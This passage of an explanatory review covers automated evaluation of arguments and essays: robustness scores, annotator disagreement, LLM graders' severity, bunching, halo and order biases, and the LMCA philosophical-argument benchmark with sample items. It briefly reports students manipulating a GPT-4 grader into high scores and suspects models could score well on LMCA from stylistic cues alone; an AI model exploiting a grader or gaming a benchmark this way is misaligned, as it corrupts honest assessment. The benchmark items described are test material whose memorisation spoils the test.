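Every score starts at 1, and the program recalculates them all until they stop changing.

Suppose a debate has three arguments. A is the one about payday loans and debt. B attacks A on the grounds that a ban would drive borrowers to illegal lenders, and C attacks B with figures from places that have a ban. Assume both attacks have full strength. C has no attackers, so it scores 1, and B scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A has a weakened attacker and a defender, so it scores 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. A therefore scores higher than the unattacked C, and higher than it would have without B's attack. This is odd for a measure of robustness, though a smaller weight on defence would remove the problem here.

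The method makes models agree more with each other. When six language models ranked the arguments in a debate directly, the average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of arguments) was 0.34 or lower. It rose to 0.62 when the same models only scored the attacks and the formula produced the ranking. Explaining the criterion to the models and asking them to apply it themselves improved agreement a little in one type of debate and made it much worse in the other.

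Misra and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict which side people find convincing. They took 6,967 online debates on which readers had voted, set some aside for tuning, and added up the scores of each side's arguments in the rest. The side with the higher total won 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between the difference in scores and the vote margin was −0.009. Con won 59% of all the debates, so always predicting Con would have been more accurate. They conclude that structural robustness and convincingness are different things.

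Robustness and persuasiveness surely are different, but this test is weak evidence of that. The attack scores came from RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that detects contradictions between sentences, and not from the language models used in the main experiments. If RoBERTa misjudged which arguments attacked which, the scores would be unrelated to the votes even if robust arguments tended to convince people. Simpler structural measures based on the same attack scores also did no better than 51%. There is also little evidence that the scores measure good reasoning. A false premise doesn't lower an argument's score if nobody in the debate challenges it, and the researchers acknowledge that they have done little checking against human judgements of robustness.

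### Noise or perspective

Low agreement between raters is a problem for every dataset here, and researchers disagree about what it means. One view treats it mainly as noise around a common standard. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier IBM dataset, calls the subjectivity of the task a barrier and addresses it with many annotators per argument and quality checks. The later IBM dataset follows the same approach. The pairwise checks partly support it, because large differences in the averaged scores predicted which argument new annotators would choose.

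The other view, perspectivism, is that people can reasonably disagree about how good an argument is. One reader may care more about evidence and another about fairness, and the average of their ratings may reflect neither reader's opinion. Perspectivists therefore want datasets to keep each person's ratings, with some information about who gave them, and want graders to predict the range of opinion as well as the average.

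IBM's own figures give this view some support. The annotators' average kappa was 0.12 on the quality question and 0.83 on whether the argument was for or against the proposal. The same people judged the same arguments on both questions, so carelessness can't be the main cause of the low figure. Another hint comes from the Dagstuhl arguments, which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had students rate using simplified definitions. Agreement was 0.37 among the students and 0.40 among the experts, but only 0.25 between the two groups. Each group seems to have had standards that the other didn't share, although the different instructions may partly explain this.

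Neither comparison rules out noise, since a person may also answer a vague question differently from one day to the next. Asking people to rate the same arguments again a month later would help separate noise from real differences in standards. If they mostly repeated their earlier answers but still disagreed with each other, the disagreement would reflect different standards.

How a grader should treat an argument that five annotators out of ten would recommend depends on why they disagree. If disagreement is noise, a score near 0.5 means the argument is mediocre. If people's standards differ, the argument may be excellent for half the audience and useless for the rest, and BERT's single score can't distinguish these cases. Differing standards also make IBM's weighting harder to defend, because it measures reliability by agreement with other annotators and so gives less weight to someone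 with consistent but unusual standards. If most annotators favour fluent assertion and a few look for missing premises, the weighting reduces the influence of the few whose judgement is closest to the experts' idea of cogency.

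## Large language models as essay graders

Training a grader usually takes hundreds or thousands of scored essays, which most teachers don't have. A large language model needs only written instructions and can grade an essay on any topic. Researchers often evaluate such a model as they would a new rater, asking how strict it is, how much of the scale it uses and which irrelevant features of an essay affect its scores.

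### How a prompt becomes a score

A typical prompt contains the essay question, the rubric, the scale, the student's essay and an instruction to give a numerical score. It may also include sample essays with human scores. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) compared prompts on 101 Austrian school-leaving exams, mainly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With the rubric but no samples, the QWK between the model's final grades and the human ones was 0.29. Adding the most similar graded exam raised it to 0.48, while adding the seven most similar raised it only to 0.38.

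The order of the samples also affected the grades. In one version, the model guessed each sample's grade and then received the correct one before the next sample. Afterwards, it graded students too harshly if the samples had run from best to worst, and too generously if they had run from worst to best.

A prompt can also ask for written reasoning, known as chain of thought. A language model writes from left to right, so its reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. In the single trial that Kubesch and colleagues ran, asking for reasoning lowered QWK from 0.40 to 0.23, although they cite an earlier study in which it made scores more accurate.

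To choose a score, the model computes a value for each possible score $k$ and converts these values into probabilities $p_k$, as Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader does. Before this conversion, it divides the values by a *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always outputs the most probable score. At a temperature of 1, it outputs each score with its unadjusted probability.

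Suppose a model assigns an essay probabilities of 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5. Choosing the most probable score gives a 4 every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a 5 in about four runs out of ten. Weighting each score by its probability gives an average, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, of 4.3. This average distinguishes the essay from one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which averages 3.7 but would also receive a 4 by the first method. If the model's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the mean of many sampled scores estimates this average. When the model reasons before scoring, the reasoning usually determines the score, so the average has to include scores from several complete responses, each with its own reasoning.

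### What fine-tuning changes

A prompted model interprets rubric terms like "adequate" and "well developed" based on its general training. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights on essays that people have already scored, so the model also learns how strict those raters are, how often they give top marks and which mistakes they overlook. This makes a large difference. On ASAP 2.0, one contestant's fine-tuned models scored more than 0.2 higher in QWK than the best prompted model in a separate study.

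Fine-tuning still needs scored essays and has the other drawbacks of any trained grader. *Calibration* takes less work. It leaves the model unchanged and corrects its scores after comparing them with human scores on a small set of essays.

### Agreement across 65 studies

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of prompted and fine-tuned language models in essay scoring. It covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, with reported QWK values from −0.10 to 0.97. The first version set aside the extreme values and described the rest as mostly between 0.30 and 0.80, or moderate to good. The revised version drops this summary and concludes that the evidence doesn't yet show whether agreement is high enough for practical use.

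The revision is better because omitting the extremes from the range makes the results look more consistent than they are. Many of the values are also below 0.70, the usual threshold for operational use.

Several things contribute to the spread:

- **The model.** GPT-4, which 32 of the studies used, usually agreed with people better than GPT-3.5, which 22 used.
- **The prompt.** In one 2023 study, a prompt that described the rubric gave a kappa of −0.10 for Google's Bard and 0.14 for ChatGPT. A prompt that added scored examples gave 0.32 and 0.53.
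- **The essays.** Agreement tended to be higher on public datasets such as ASAP than on small sets of classroom writing.
- **The reporting.** Some studies give only their best result out of dozens, while others give an average or the full range.
- **The human scores.** When raters disagree with each other, no model can agree closely with all of them.

Li and colleagues stress that these are impressions from reading the studies, because few studies varied one factor at a time. Agreement with human raters could vary nearly as much within a single study as across all of them. One study from 2024 reported QWK values from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset. A figure for GPT-4's agreement with human raters is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt and essays were used.

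### Overall scores and trait scores

In 2026, Kucia and colleagues tested five openly available models, Llama 3.1 in three sizes and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two, on more than 39,000 essays from three datasets. They used one prompt that only named the traits to score and another that included the full rubric. These are the QWK figures for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five:

| Dataset | What the model scored | Trait names only | Full rubric |
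|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (American school students) | One overall score | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE (English learners) | Six traits | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| DREsS (English learners) | Three traits | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The full rubric helped when the model had to give one overall score, but hurt when it had to score several traits. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long definitions of several traits interfere with each other. The 405-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse than the 70-billion one on every dataset, so size alone didn't determine the results. GPT-OSS 120B reached only 0.30 at best.

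When given only the names of the traits, Llama 3.1 70B did much better on ELLIPSE for cohesion (QWK 0.57) than for grammar (0.20). The low grammar result is mostly due to harshness, since the model's grammar scores averaged about one point too low on a five-point scale. Putting the reported averages and spreads into the QWK formula gives a correlation of about 0.50 between the model's grammar scores and the human ones, and adding a constant to remove the average error would raise QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49. The same correction barely changes the cohesion result, so the gap between the two traits shrinks from 0.36 to about 0.09.

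*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker agreement with human raters. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout on two sets of the original ASAP essays and part of DREsS. No model reached a QWK of 0.30 on the ASAP essays, where the QWK between two human raters was 0.72. The best result on DREsS was 0.34. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones, and giving the models scored examples produced modest, irregular gains.

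The title claims more than these QWK figures support. On one ASAP set, Llama 3's scores correlated with human scores at 0.57, so it ranked the essays moderately well despite a QWK below 0.30. The rest of the disagreement comes from how it used the scoring scale, which calibration can partly fix.

### Severity

*Severity* is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others would give the same essays. The standard way to estimate it is the many-facet Rasch model. For student $n$, task $i$ and rater $j$, the odds of a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ are given by

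$$\ln\frac{P_{k}}{P_{k-1}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k,$$

where $B_n$ is the student's ability, $D_i$ the difficulty of the task, $C_j$ the severity of the rater and $F_k$ the difficulty of reaching that score level. Suppose a student has an even chance of a 4 instead of a 3 from one rater. With a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the odds fall from 1 to about 0.37, so the chance of the 4 drops to 27%.

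*Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026) used this model to compare ten language models with expert raters on two types of writing task. The ten were ChatGPT 3.5, 4 and 4o, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, 1.5 Pro and 2.0, and DeepSeek V3 and R1. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did best on accuracy, consistency and rater effects. Jiao and colleagues declined to rank the models because the sample was small.

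A larger study, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), covers models released in 2026. He had twelve models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. He is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, but he fixed his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The table shows six of the twelve models, including the newest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

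| Model | Average difference from human score (0–1000 scale) | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The correlations are nearly the same, but Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 219 points lower on average than Llama 3.3 did. A school that chose between them by correlation alone would miss this difference. The comparison with human graders is less certain, because the human scores came from websites that mark practice essays and publish little about their raters.

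Results were similar for English essays with better documented scores. On four sets from the original ASAP data, the average scores of two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the scale. The gap between the harshest and most lenient language models was 15% to 33%, and every model was harsher than the human raters on every set. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the models' order from harshest to most lenient, so a model that is lenient with one prompt may be harsh with another.

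Updates can change severity too. Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had. A school that switched versions between two year groups would see scores fall sharply even if both groups wrote equally well. Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays after every update. In his data, twenty essays would have been enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time.

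#### How much calibration helps

Calibration removes the average error but not the disagreements about particular essays. With 100 human-scored essays for each model, subtracting the average difference between model and human scores reduced the typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160. Ten essays were enough for most of that improvement, reducing the error to 167.

The benefit of calibration is clearer in pass-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed essays that human raters had passed, and these made up 56% of all the essays. Calibration cut this share to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that human raters had failed. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors by the human raters, since each essay had only one human score. The model and the human raters would still disagree on about a quarter of the essays, which is too many for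 a model to make pass-fail decisions alone.

Scoring an essay several times has limited benefit. Nine of the twelve models met the study's standard of reliability after one run. More runs make a score steadier but don't correct a consistent bias, so if a model scores an essay 150 points too low, the average of ten runs will also be about 150 points too low.

### Central tendency

*Central tendency* means scoring close to the middle of the scale. Raters can also bunch scores near the top or bottom, but strictly the term covers only the middle. On the Austrian exams, Mixtral 8x7B gave every exam a 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, and DeepSeek-R1 32B never gave a grade better than 3. Llama 3.3 used more of the scale, but even with the best prompt its final grade matched the human grade on only 32.8% of exams.

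Mathew and colleagues found that their models tended to overrate essays with low human scores and underrate those with high ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they grouped the essays by the same human scores that they compared with the models' scores, which causes regression to the mean. A very low score from one rater often reflects bad luck as well as bad writing, so a perfectly accurate grader would score the essay higher. Similarly, very high scores often reflect some good luck, so the same grader would score those essays lower.

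Sunkavalli avoided the problem by grouping the ASAP essays by the first rater's score and comparing the models with the second rater's. The pattern remained on sets 1 and 7, which Mathew and colleagues had used, but disappeared on set 2 and reversed on set 8. Models therefore do compress the scale on some tasks, and a constant correction can't fix that. A linear correction, which also stretches the scores, did slightly better on the Portuguese essays, though the difference was within the margin of error.

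#### A university course in Italy

Bunching also explains much of the poor result in a real classroom. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) used 67 project proposals from a master's course in psychology in Milan. Each proposal was written in Italian, was 2,500 to 3,000 words long, and described a way to improve well-being. Teachers scored them for pertinence, coherence, originality and feasibility, with a maximum total of 30.

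GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 3.1 and DeepSeek Prover v2 then scored each essay three times. Their QWK with the teachers' totals was between −0.04 and 0.02, so agreement was no better than chance. The correlations were also close to zero, which means calibration would not have helped.

However, the scores varied little. The teachers' scores averaged 26.3 with a standard deviation of 2.2, while Claude's averaged 29.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.6. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini gave every essay full marks for pertinence. When nearly all essays get nearly the same score, small random differences decide the ranking. This is probably also why three runs of the same model ranked the essays with little consistency.

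The study doesn't show how well two teachers would have agreed, because nobody recorded which teacher gave which score. If their agreement was also low, the models' failure would be less surprising. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using models this way, because a model that gives almost every proposal between 28 and 30 can't help a teacher decide which ones are good. These teachers were also looking for practical judgement about psychology, which is harder to assess than fluent English.

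### Halo effect

The halo effect is a particular problem for feedback. If a model's grammar score mostly reflects its overall impression of the essay, the student learns little about their grammar. Sunkavalli measured the effect by removing what the Rasch model could explain from each trait score and checking whether the remainders were still correlated. When language models and trained raters scored the same ASAP essays, the median model showed less halo than either rater. The models had seemed to show more halo in an earlier comparison, but there they had scored Portuguese essays and the raters English ones. He considers it unresolved whether models show more halo than human raters.

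Asking for each trait in a separate prompt roughly halved the effect in six cheaper models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. This suggests that the scores influence each other when a model writes them in one answer. Using separate prompts takes several times as many requests.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked inside the models for separate traits, such as grammar. They studied 25 small open models scoring answers from an English test for Taiwanese college students. For each of 26 good answers, they had Llama 3.3 write versions that were each worse in one trait, and two trained raters checked the results. They took the average difference in a model's internal activity between the good answers and the worse versions as the model's "direction" for that trait.

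They then pushed the activity along one of these directions while the model was scoring. If a model treated grammar and vocabulary separately, pushing along the grammar direction should restore the score of an answer with damaged grammar more than pushing along the vocabulary direction would. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2% of the total effect, and it was no larger in the seven models that agreed best with human raters. In the longer tasks, the directions for different traits were partly distinct but affected the score in much the same way.

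This is direct evidence of something like a halo effect, but only in models with up to about 10 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each direction was also based on 5 to 12 pairs of answers. The models that schools use may separate the traits better.

### Sensitivity to length

Trained graders often rely on length, but the evidence that prompted models do the same is mixed. Kucia and colleagues compared how strongly human scores and Llama 3.1 70B's scores correlated with word count. On ASAP 2.0, the correlation was 0.71 for human scores and 0.47 for the model's. On ELLIPSE, it was 0.18 for human scores and 0.33 for the model's, and on DREsS there was almost no difference.

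They interpret the ASAP 2.0 result as a sign that the model follows the rubric more strictly. But a less accurate score correlates less with everything, including length. The reported figures imply that the model's scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.6, and the human scores correlated with word count at 0.71. If the model's scores were related to length only through what they shared with the human scores, their correlation with word count would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. The actual figure is slightly higher, so the result is not evidence that the model was less biased toward long essays than the human raters were.

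Mathew and colleagues examined the essays on which models and people disagreed most. The models gave scores that were too high to short essays that answered the question in readable prose but barely developed a point. They gave scores that were too low to long, well-argued essays with small errors in spelling or punctuation, some of which had received full marks from the human raters. So a short answer with clean sentences might score better with a language model than with a teacher, which is the opposite of the advice for a student facing e-rater.

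### Order effects in pairwise comparison

A teacher can avoid the problem of severity by asking a model which of two essays is better, but the answer may depend on the order of the essays. When Ocampo and colleagues had models compare arguments, two of the models tended to choose whichever came second.

An extra term in the Bradley-Terry model describes this effect. If essay $i$ comes first,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+\delta)}},$$

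where $\delta$ is the advantage of first place. Suppose a model chooses the first of two equally good essays 70% of the time, so $\delta$ is about 0.85. An essay that should win 75% of its comparisons will win 88% when it comes first and only 56% when it comes second. The simple remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the model chooses the same essay twice, or a tie if it doesn't. This doubles the cost, and it can't help a model whose answer depends entirely on position.

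### Preference for machine-written text

A model may also favour text written by a language model over human text that people consider just as good. High scores for machine-written text, such as those for GPT-4.1's debate speeches, do not prove this, because the text may be better.

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores for news summaries with human judgements. GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to those by professional writers, even in the group where human judges preferred the writers' versions. The models are old and the study covered summaries rather than essays, but an essay grader with the same bias would reward students for submitting a chatbot's work. A school could test for this bias by having teachers and the model score the same unlabelled mix of student and chatbot essays.

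### Fairness across groups of writers

A model can be accurate on average and still grade one group of students less fairly than another. There is little direct evidence on whether prompted essay graders do this. According to Kubesch and colleagues, Schaller and colleagues compared three kinds of grader, including one based on a large language model, on writing by German learners with different cognitive abilities. All three were fair as long as the training data included enough students from the group being graded. Otherwise, they became less accurate, and their grades were not guaranteed to be fair.

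The models' harshness on grammar may put English learners at particular risk. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a native speaker's standard if the prompt doesn't mention the writer's age or first language. That is plausible, but Mathew and colleagues told their models what grade the students were in and saw no consistent improvement. Neither study compared learners with native speakers on the same task, so the harshness could affect both groups equally.

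Compression would be unfair in another way, because it lowers the scores of the strongest writers and raises those of the weakest. A better test would compare average human and model scores for each group, as Texas does with its scoring engine. Researchers could do this with the demographic data in ASAP 2.0, without collecting new essays.

### A course with over 1,000 students

Students may accept a language model as a grader despite these faults. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a university course in Taiwan in which GPT-4 graded the assignments of 1,028 students. The teachers provided the grading instructions, and students had free access to the grader.

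Students generally found grading by a large language model acceptable when they could use the grader freely themselves. Their main complaint was that it sometimes failed to follow its grading instructions and gave unreasonable scores. Their approval is evidence about convenience and trust more than accuracy, since students who can try the grader in advance have less reason to fear an unexpected score. Some students also manipulated the grader into giving high scores to work that did not meet the rubric.

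## Judging philosophical arguments against expert ratings

Crowd workers rated IBM's short arguments with a single yes-or-no answer each. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of philosophical arguments that experts rated on seven scales, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on even a short one. The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is a test for LLM judges. Each item pairs a *position*, a statement or argument, with a *critique* that tries to refute it. A model rates the critique, and the researchers compare its ratings with the experts'.

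### Judging an argument when the conclusion is contested

Cooper and colleagues call a question *conceptual* if nobody has the right answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. One example is whether humans have free will. The Riemann hypothesis is not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

Conceptual questions have no answer key, but the dataset is based on the premise that people can still judge an argument if they know what it responds to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good they produce, and Bob objects that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. If Alice has said nothing about infinite cases, Bob's objection is sensible and hard to dispute. If she has limited her claim to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant. A rater can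 work this out without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

In support, the researchers point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but those on opposing sides often agree on which arguments matter. The premise is harder to apply when a position depends entirely on the existence of God and a critique simply denies that God exists, because a rater has to take a side to say how strong the critique is. Critiques that appeal to intuition cause a similar problem, because people tend to find an example convincing when they already like its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than different readings of the texts did, but they accept that this might not have been true for other raters.

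### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader tell exactly what it argues? |
| Dead weight | What share of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
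| Single issue | Does it keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position offers two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being right, so that the conclusion has a 75% chance. Showing that one reason is false would reduce this to 50%, a third lower, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique is only half convincing, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. The rater then adjusts this product for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall rating.

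Raters often give different scores for strength and centrality but arrive at similar products of the two. For example, one critique attacks the claim that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. Four raters scored the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94, but those who rated strength higher did not always rate centrality higher, and the products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34. The researchers therefore ignore disagreements about strength or centrality alone.

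The rubric addresses several easy ways to look persuasive. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, nor do complaints that would fit any text, such as that the position doesn't justify its claims. If a position has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one, the critique should get a very low score. However, adding a failed argument to a good critique usually leaves the product unchanged and lowers only the correctness score. A writer who isn't sure which objection works therefore has some reason to include them all, although the errors should reduce the overall rating.

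### How the experts made and revised the ratings

The first version of the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. The positions came from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but five critiques, and five other people added 512 ratings between them. Some ratings took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, a post announcing an early release.

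Raters first worked without seeing each other's scores. When two of them differed widely, they discussed why, and either could add a new rating if the other had noticed something they had missed. The dataset also keeps the original ratings. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest LLM judges. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but nothing prompted her to recheck a rating when she and a judge had made the same mistake, so her corrections will have tended to bring the ratings closer to the judges'.

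To find out how well careful people agree, four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This supports the premise well, but the group was small, and four of the six raters were the dataset's authors, who may share ideas about good philosophy that other philosophers would reject.

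The dataset has since grown by about half. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Most of the team now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two members work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

### The Aunt Dahlia argument

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", or a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

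According to one critique, the argument is valid but fails to bridge the is-ought gap because its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

The experts are right. The first premise includes the word "ought", but only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. The report is true as long as she holds the belief, even if Bertie has no duty to marry anyone. Similarly, saying that a child believes in Santa Claus doesn't imply that Santa exists.

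The moral claim is hidden in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same experts rated it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

In its written reasoning, Opus 4 identified the first premise as a description of a belief, which was enough to reject the critique. It then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and rated the critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

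The bad critique also resembles the good one. Both are short and clear, and in both the critic accepts that the argument is valid but finds an "ought" hidden in a premise. They differ mainly in which premise that is. Critics often object that arguments of this kind hide a moral claim in a premise, so a grader that recognised the objection without checking it would rate both critiques highly.

### Measuring errors in ranking

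The 2025 paper's first measure is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which compares critiques of the same position. Let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be an expert's overall ratings of two critiques, with $r_i$ the higher, and let $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$ be the model's. The loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j,\\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j,\\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j. \end{cases}$$

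The researchers average this over all the pairs for a position and then over all positions. A lower score is better. The weighting penalizes a model only slightly for reversing the order of two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43, a difference that could easily be noise.

Cooper rated the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 1.00 and 0.00, a gap of 1.00. Suppose a model gives the bad critique 0.9, as Opus 4 did. If it gives the good one 0.95, the order is right and the loss is 0. If it gives both 0.9, the loss is 0.5. If it gives the good one 0.85, the order is wrong and the loss is 1.00.

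A model can therefore have no ranking error while rating a worthless critique 0.9. The paper's second measure, the *custom weighted loss*, detects this by comparing the ratings themselves. The error in the overall rating gets half the weight, and the errors in the other ratings share the rest, with strength and centrality multiplied together and treated as one rating. If the expert found the critique very unclear, the loss uses only the overall and clarity ratings. On the bad critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product of strength and centrality, and 1.0 on correctness, and matched her on everything else. Its loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.73.

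### The first results

In the 2025 tests on 856 pairs of critiques, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-pro had the lowest ranking errors, at 0.080 and 0.083, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090 and Claude Opus 4 at 0.099. The margins of error were almost 0.02, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173, and the small GPT-4.1 nano did no better.

Random ratings put half of the pairs in the wrong order, so a judge that got every pair wrong would have an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error was 23% of that maximum, which is much better than chance, but it agreed with Cooper less than another expert, Caspar Oesterheld, did. On the 209 critiques that both experts had rated, Oesterheld's custom weighted loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208.

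Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. These are the ranking errors for six models with and without it:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
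| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

The researchers made ten such comparisons, some of them between two closely related models. Reasoning lowered the error in six, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, for an average improvement of only about 0.001. Their best guess is that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

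Every model was prompted to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning before they gave a score. The comparison therefore shows only that a longer, specially trained form of reasoning added little to this, not that models judge equally well without thinking.

### Current scores

The current measure is the LMCA score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better, and the earlier ranking errors cannot be converted into LMCA scores. The LMCA score compares critiques across the whole dataset instead of within each position. Like any correlation, it does not change if a model rates every critique higher or lower by the same amount.

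Because the experts' ratings contain noise, Cooper and colleagues estimate that agreement with them can reach at most about 85. If that figure comes from Uto's formula, the expert ratings have a reliability of about 0.72, compared with 0.59 for ten crowd workers on IBM's arguments. A few careful experts may therefore give more reliable ratings than ten crowd workers answering quickly, though the two datasets contain very different texts.

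LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A test of whether a model's probability estimates and preferences are consistent makes up another 20%, and a test of decision theory questions makes up the remaining 20%. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The estimated ceiling for the index is about 91.

Opus 5's 73.6 is its score on the whole index, which combines LMCA with two other tests, so it doesn't directly measure how well the model judges arguments. Its LMCA score must be at least 56, because it would have needed that to reach 73.6 even with a perfect 100 on both of the other tests. The team describes the best LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling of 85. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects LMCA scores to start reaching the ceiling in about August 2027.

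These scores can't show whether the early finding about reasoning still holds, because the index runs each model only at its highest reasoning effort. Newer models do better, but that could be due to better reasoning, more knowledge or both. The finding is therefore best treated as a result about the models of 2025. Anyone with access to the dataset, which is available only on request, could easily repeat the comparison with a current model.

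### One main rater

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques have only one, and nearly all of those are hers. On these critiques, a model's score depends on how closely it agrees with her, even if her standards are unusual or a different rating would also be sensible.

One of the three disagreements that remained after discussion shows how much the choice of rater can matter. The position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it would be odd to say that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but someone born without legs is not. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If she had been the only rater, a model's score of 0.70 would have seemed far too high.

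Most of her ratings are probably less unusual than this, since the other raters' scores were generally close to hers. The estimated ceiling also accounts for disagreement between raters, but not for biases they share, and several of them have worked together on this dataset for over a year.

### What style gives away

Cooper and colleagues warn that the machine-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the team wrote are almost always strong and have a distinctive style. They suspect a model could do well on the dataset just by noticing such differences.

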